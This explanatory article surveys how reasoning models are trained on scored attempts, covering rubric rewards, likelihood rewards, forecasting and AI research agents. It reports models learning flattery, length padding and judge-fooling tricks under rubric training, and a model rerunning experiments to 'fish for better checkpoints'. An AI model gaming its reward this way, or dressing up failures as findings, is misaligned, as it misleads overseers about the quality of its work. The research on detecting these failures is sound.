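Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects, but models trained on scored attempts carried them over more consistently than models trained by imitation. The researchers think this is because training on scored attempts changes a model less, and they found that it led to a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Another measurement fits this explanation less well. On the last four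 tests, the two kinds of training had shifted the model's internal activity by nearly the same amount (36.9 for scored attempts and 38.2 for imitation), yet the average scores were 53.2 for scored attempts and 21.1 for imitation.

This is good evidence that training on mathematics can help elsewhere without damaging what a model already knew. It is weaker evidence about open-ended reasoning, because all eight tests have answers that a program can check. It also doesn't show that human demonstrations cause damage, since the imitation-trained copy learned from another model. Even on checkable tasks, Sun and colleagues found that their model learned to combine skills it had practiced but still failed at problems that needed a different idea.

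### Scoring answers against a rubric

Developers can also train on other subjects directly. Many subjects have answer keys of their own, and a project called General-Reasoner trained on 200,000 questions in fields including physics, finance and policy. An answer key is little use for judging advice to a patient, however. One substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular question. A language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria an answer meets. Each criterion has a weight, and the score is

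score = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

An answer key is the special case of a single criterion, that the final answer is correct.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* with Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. The model made 16 attempts at each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged them, and GRPO updated the model. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model on about 3,500 realistic medical conversations from HealthBench, which come with criteria written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others.

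| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives an overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge sees a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge sees a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Judge sees a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Compared with training on the judge's overall score, using a rubric or a reference answer alone improved results by about 8 points, and using a rubric written from a reference answer improved them by 12. Part of the benefit therefore came from having a good answer available, which someone has to supply.

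GPT-4o mini scored the answers in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. GPQA is a more independent check because it has an answer key. On GPQA, a model trained with scientific rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's overall scores. The corresponding figure on HealthBench was 31%.

### How a wrong answer can outscore a right one

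One question in the science data asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) could affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence that correctly picks ethanol. The table shows how that sentence and a detailed answer that wrongly picks benzene score under the weights Gunjal and colleagues used for their weighted sums.

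| Criterion | Weight | One correct sentence | Detailed but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks ethanol | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Contrasts polar ethanol with nonpolar benzene | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Discusses Ksp, a constant used for the solubility of ionic compounds | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains immulcifiers with an example | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Analyzes the chemical properties | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Avoids treating boric acid as ionic | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
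| Adds further detail | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **5.3** | **1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36** | **4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81** |

The wrong answer scores more than twice as much as the right one. It would still score lower than an equally detailed answer that picked ethanol, so training favors the right conclusion, other things being equal. But the right conclusion adds no more to the score than the contrast between the two solvents does.

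An answer can also meet every criterion and still be full of errors. Suppose it picks ethanol and makes all the required points, but invents a chemical effect for immulcifiers and several measurements. No criterion covers those statements, so it scores 1. A careful answer that meets the other six criteria, but explains that "immulcifier" isn't an established term and gives no example, scores 4.6 / 5.3, or 0.87, so training would favor the answer with the invented claims.

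Adding a criterion for factual accuracy would help only if the judge could recognize the false statements. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results when the judge read the rubric and then gave a single score. This lets the judge mark down an obvious mistake that the rubric doesn't mention, but the score again depends on the judge's general opinion.

### Do other judges see the improvement?

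*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter test. After training a model against one judge, the researchers had three strong models from different families judge its answers. When the training judge was weak, it gave credit for criteria that the other judges marked as unmet. In what appears to be the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that the share of newly credited medical criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training.

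There was no such rise with a strong training judge. But when independent judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. The trained model had got better at meeting the rubric's criteria, but its answers had apparently got worse in ways the criteria left out.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the tricks that models learn from rubric training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Models found and exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two.

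A developer can watch for such tricks by having a second judge score the model's answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps and looks for a widening gap between the two judges' scores. A judge that is always slightly too generous doesn't affect this test, because a constant bias doesn't widen the gap.

But the same trick may fool both judges. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained against judges that reason before scoring also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to check them. These models won 89.6% of comparisons in a creative-writing test. Agreement between two language models is therefore weaker evidence than an answer key or a careful human reading, though human judges have weaknesses too.

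Rubrics are more reliable when used alongside an exact check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes projects that add rubric criteria for the reasoning in mathematics problems. With an answer key alone, a lucky guess would count as correct.

### Scoring reasoning by the likelihood of a reference answer

Suppose a question asks why a bridge collapsed, and the reference answer is "metal fatigue". A program that compares words would reject "a crack grew under repeated loads", although the two answers agree. Instead of asking a judge, a developer can let the model write its reasoning, attach the reference answer, and measure how probable the model finds it:

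score = π(reference answer | question and reasoning)

Reasoning that leads towards fatigue makes the reference answer more probable, so it scores higher. The model doesn't see the reference answer while it reasons.

For short answers with only one correct form, the likelihood score is the same on average as the score from an answer key. If the model would give the reference answer 30% of the time after some piece of reasoning, an exact checker gives that reasoning 1 point in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. The likelihood score is 0.3 every time, so it has no noise from the choice of final answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) makes this argument formally and shows that the resulting estimate of the policy gradient has lower variance.

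Long answers get very low probabilities because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. If a model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 70,000. *RLPR* (2025) notes that a similar method was limited to answers of fewer than seven tokens. It averages the token probabilities instead, which in this example would give 0.8 for an answer of any length.

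*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) handles differences in wording another way. It scores the model's final answer by how likely the model would be to produce the reference answer, given its own answer. A model that has answered "0.5" should be quite likely to produce "1/2", so its answer gets partial credit, whereas an exact comparison would give it none.

All these methods still need a reference answer, and they score reasoning by how probable it makes that answer. This suits questions with one correct answer that people can phrase in several ways. A good housing plan that differs from the reference plan would score badly, because it doesn't make the reference plan's wording more probable. *DARL* (2026), which aims to encourage more varied answers, also describes the score as the model's own confidence in the reference. There is no outside judge, so a developer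 needs a separate test to tell whether higher confidence came from better reasoning.

The HealthBench results give a rough idea of how useful a reference answer is, but the judge compared the meaning of two answers, which is a less strict test than likelihood.

### Waiting for the outcome

A developer can score a forecast without a judge by waiting to see what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

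| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The honest forecast has the best possible average score, so exaggerating doesn't help a model in the long run. But the overconfident forecast scores better than the honest one 70% of the time, so training needs many events before the averages matter.

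GRPO's usual normalization would make this worse, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between scores. With two attempts, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The 90% forecast would then gain in seven cases out of ten and lose in three, so training would favor it even though its average score is worse. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on resolved events, subtracting the group mean but not dividing by the standard deviation. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push predictions towards 0% or 100%, and this arithmetic may be one reason. The same paper reports that earlier projects had improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%.

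*Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model to search for evidence as well as make predictions. The model has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. It trained on more than 2,100 questions whose answers were already known, taken from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The model could search the web and read pages and financial data, but filters removed anything published after each question's cutoff date. Its reward was based on the Brier score.

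Training improved the model's calibration by 30% to 40%, and its average number of searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant called the soft Brier score, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the cost. The forecasts were scored against real events, so the model could not improve its score through flattery. However, if information about the outcomes leaked through the filters, the result would look like forecasting skill.

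The difference of 0.002 is also tiny. With 265 questions, it would be statistically clear only if the two models' scores usually differed by less than about 0.016 per question. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives an ordinary Brier score of 0.25. If the soft version uses the same scale, neither model did better than that on these questions. The improvement in calibration and the low cost are more impressive than the narrow win.

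Forecasts are easier to score than most other attempts judged by real outcomes, because a prediction doesn't normally change the event. A developer can collect any number of forecasts about the same past event and score them all. In contrast, a chemist's old notebooks contain results only for the compounds she made. If a model proposes a different compound, someone has to make and test it before the proposal can be scored.

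### Does a task have to be repeatable?

That difference is central to an argument Dwarkesh Patel made in June 2026. (He is not the Patel who wrote the tutorial on policy gradients.) In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he asks why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at mathematics or code. Checking whether a model has ordered the right item from a shop is easy, but a thousand copies can't practice the same purchase on Amazon because the company would detect and block them.

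Patel concludes that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point, as they can with copies of a software project. With GRPO, learning from 16 attempts at winning one court case would require trying the same case 16 times, with the same judge and jury and no memory of the earlier trials. Founding a company or running for office takes months or years, and the world has changed by the next attempt.

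Slow progress at using computers is only suggestive evidence for this. Patel mentions two other causes: models have far less high-quality visual material than text to learn from, and video quickly reaches the limit of how much input a model can handle. He expects the problem to shrink as models become good enough at programming to build accurate copies of websites and applications, but he sees no comparable way to copy an election. He argues that current models will struggle wherever experience is scarce, because they need so many attempts to learn anything.

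In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton are more hopeful about learning from the world. They imagine models that act over months or years and learn from measurable results. For example, a user might ask for help getting fitter, and the model would score its own advice by the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user's feedback would change which measurements count.

Patel agrees that models should learn from their work with users, and says that developers are wasting their most valuable data. But his argument also counts against relying on current training methods to do this. Many things besides the advice affect whether a user gets fitter, and nobody can rerun the year with different advice to find out which part helped. The measurements can also be misleading. A system that earns points for daily steps might encourage someone to walk on an injured ankle. The user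 could correct this, but then the score again depends on a person noticing the harm, and a model can learn to satisfy people without helping them.

### The hope that variety produces general skill

Patel also describes the opposing view, which he attributes to the leading AI companies. On this view, they don't need a simulator for every profession if practice on millions of checkable tasks teaches a model how to work in general. Such a model would plan, notice its errors, recover from them and pick up new skills. It could then learn an unfamiliar job from the information it is given, without further training.

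The math-only experiment by Huan and colleagues gives this view some support, since skills spread to subjects outside the training. In the discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI developer Zyphra says that training on scored attempts already generalizes in practice. He considers it possible but unlikely that models will master every training environment and still fail in the real world. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, says in the same discussion that poor judgment and an inability to check their own work could continue to limit models.

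A more direct test is whether models improve with practice at something new. The research institute Epoch AI had models play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game, repeatedly and let them write down lessons for later games. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that they learned from experience. Strong models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had not improved after 30 attempts. This is evidence against current models having a general ability to learn on the job, although a single game can't rule it out for other kinds of work.

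Patel sees another warning in a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may get worse when they handle texts longer than those they trained on. Patel reasons that if skills don't carry over from short tasks to long ones, they may not carry over from office work to building a company. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about input length, not the ability to plan.

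### Research as a test case

In research, a program can check whether an experiment runs without errors, but it can't check the judgment needed to choose an experiment that would settle the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system the main questions from two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. They called this a shadow evaluation because the system worked on the same questions as the original researchers, who then reviewed its work.

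The system was Claude Opus 4.8 running in software that let it use a computer, search the web and delegate work to copies of itself. For each paper, it had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate budget for experiments. It did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken machines. The original researchers found its first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

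They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The system had tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them quickly and written up the failures as findings. On one project, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other, it gave up on all six of its approaches within 14 hours and didn't try a fundamentally new one in the roughly 110 hours that remained. Both projects ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

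The system also asked other AI reviewers for comments. Its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The system responded mainly by adding qualifications. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case AI reviews could provide scores for training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

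Two papers are a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software had similar problems, which makes it less likely that one model or program caused them.

### When research has a score

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives a model a numerical target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how researchers asked models to invent a training method that would beat an existing one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that the models had not seen.

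On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. After Owen and Bye accounted for the training time it added and excluded inflated results, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant reward hacking in their experiment, perhaps because, unlike InnovationEval, it didn't give the models a number to raise.

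Newer models had probably read about SDPO during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method without mentioning it, but its version still fell short of the original. This suggests that coming up with a good idea and carrying it out were both difficult.

Other results from 2026 are much better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in models, such as deception and flattery. Public tests measured each behavior, and each training run took about half an hour on one GPU. The best methods worked on tests the system had not used and outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is the same model whose papers the experts rejected. It did well when it could try many methods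 and get a score for each, although a few hours of human work is also easier to beat than a research paper that took months.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests judgment more directly. In eight unpublished research tasks, the model being tested decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate model writes all the code. It is compared with the best of at least two human experts on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' results with 2.3 times less experimental computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' advantage on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their advantage in final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

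TasteVal is evidence that recent models can design experiments better than the experts Sherburn recruited, so the rejected papers may already understate what the newest models can do. But each task comes with a fixed problem and a score, so the models don't have to decide whether the problem is worth solving or when to abandon it for a better one. Opus 4.8 had the most trouble with those decisions.

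### Why these tests can't isolate the training method

These results are what we would expect if scored attempts mainly improve work that has a score, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Published papers describe successful research much more fully than the dead ends and changes of mind that came before it, so a model trained to imitate them could have the same weakness. Tasks with quick, clear scores are also easier for anyone, whatever their training.

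The models also went through several kinds of training whose details their developers keep secret. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so its failure in InnovationEval may partly reflect that decision, unless Epoch had access to an unrestricted version. The software surrounding a model also affects results. Kirgis and colleagues changed that software when they switched to GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could confirm the failures but not trace their cause.

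They did compare one model, Opus 4.8, with itself. In trial runs with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, its literature reviews and writing were much worse than in the main experiment, but it made the same basic mistakes. A similar comparison of a model before and after training on scored attempts could isolate the effect of that training, especially if experts graded the results without knowing which version produced them.
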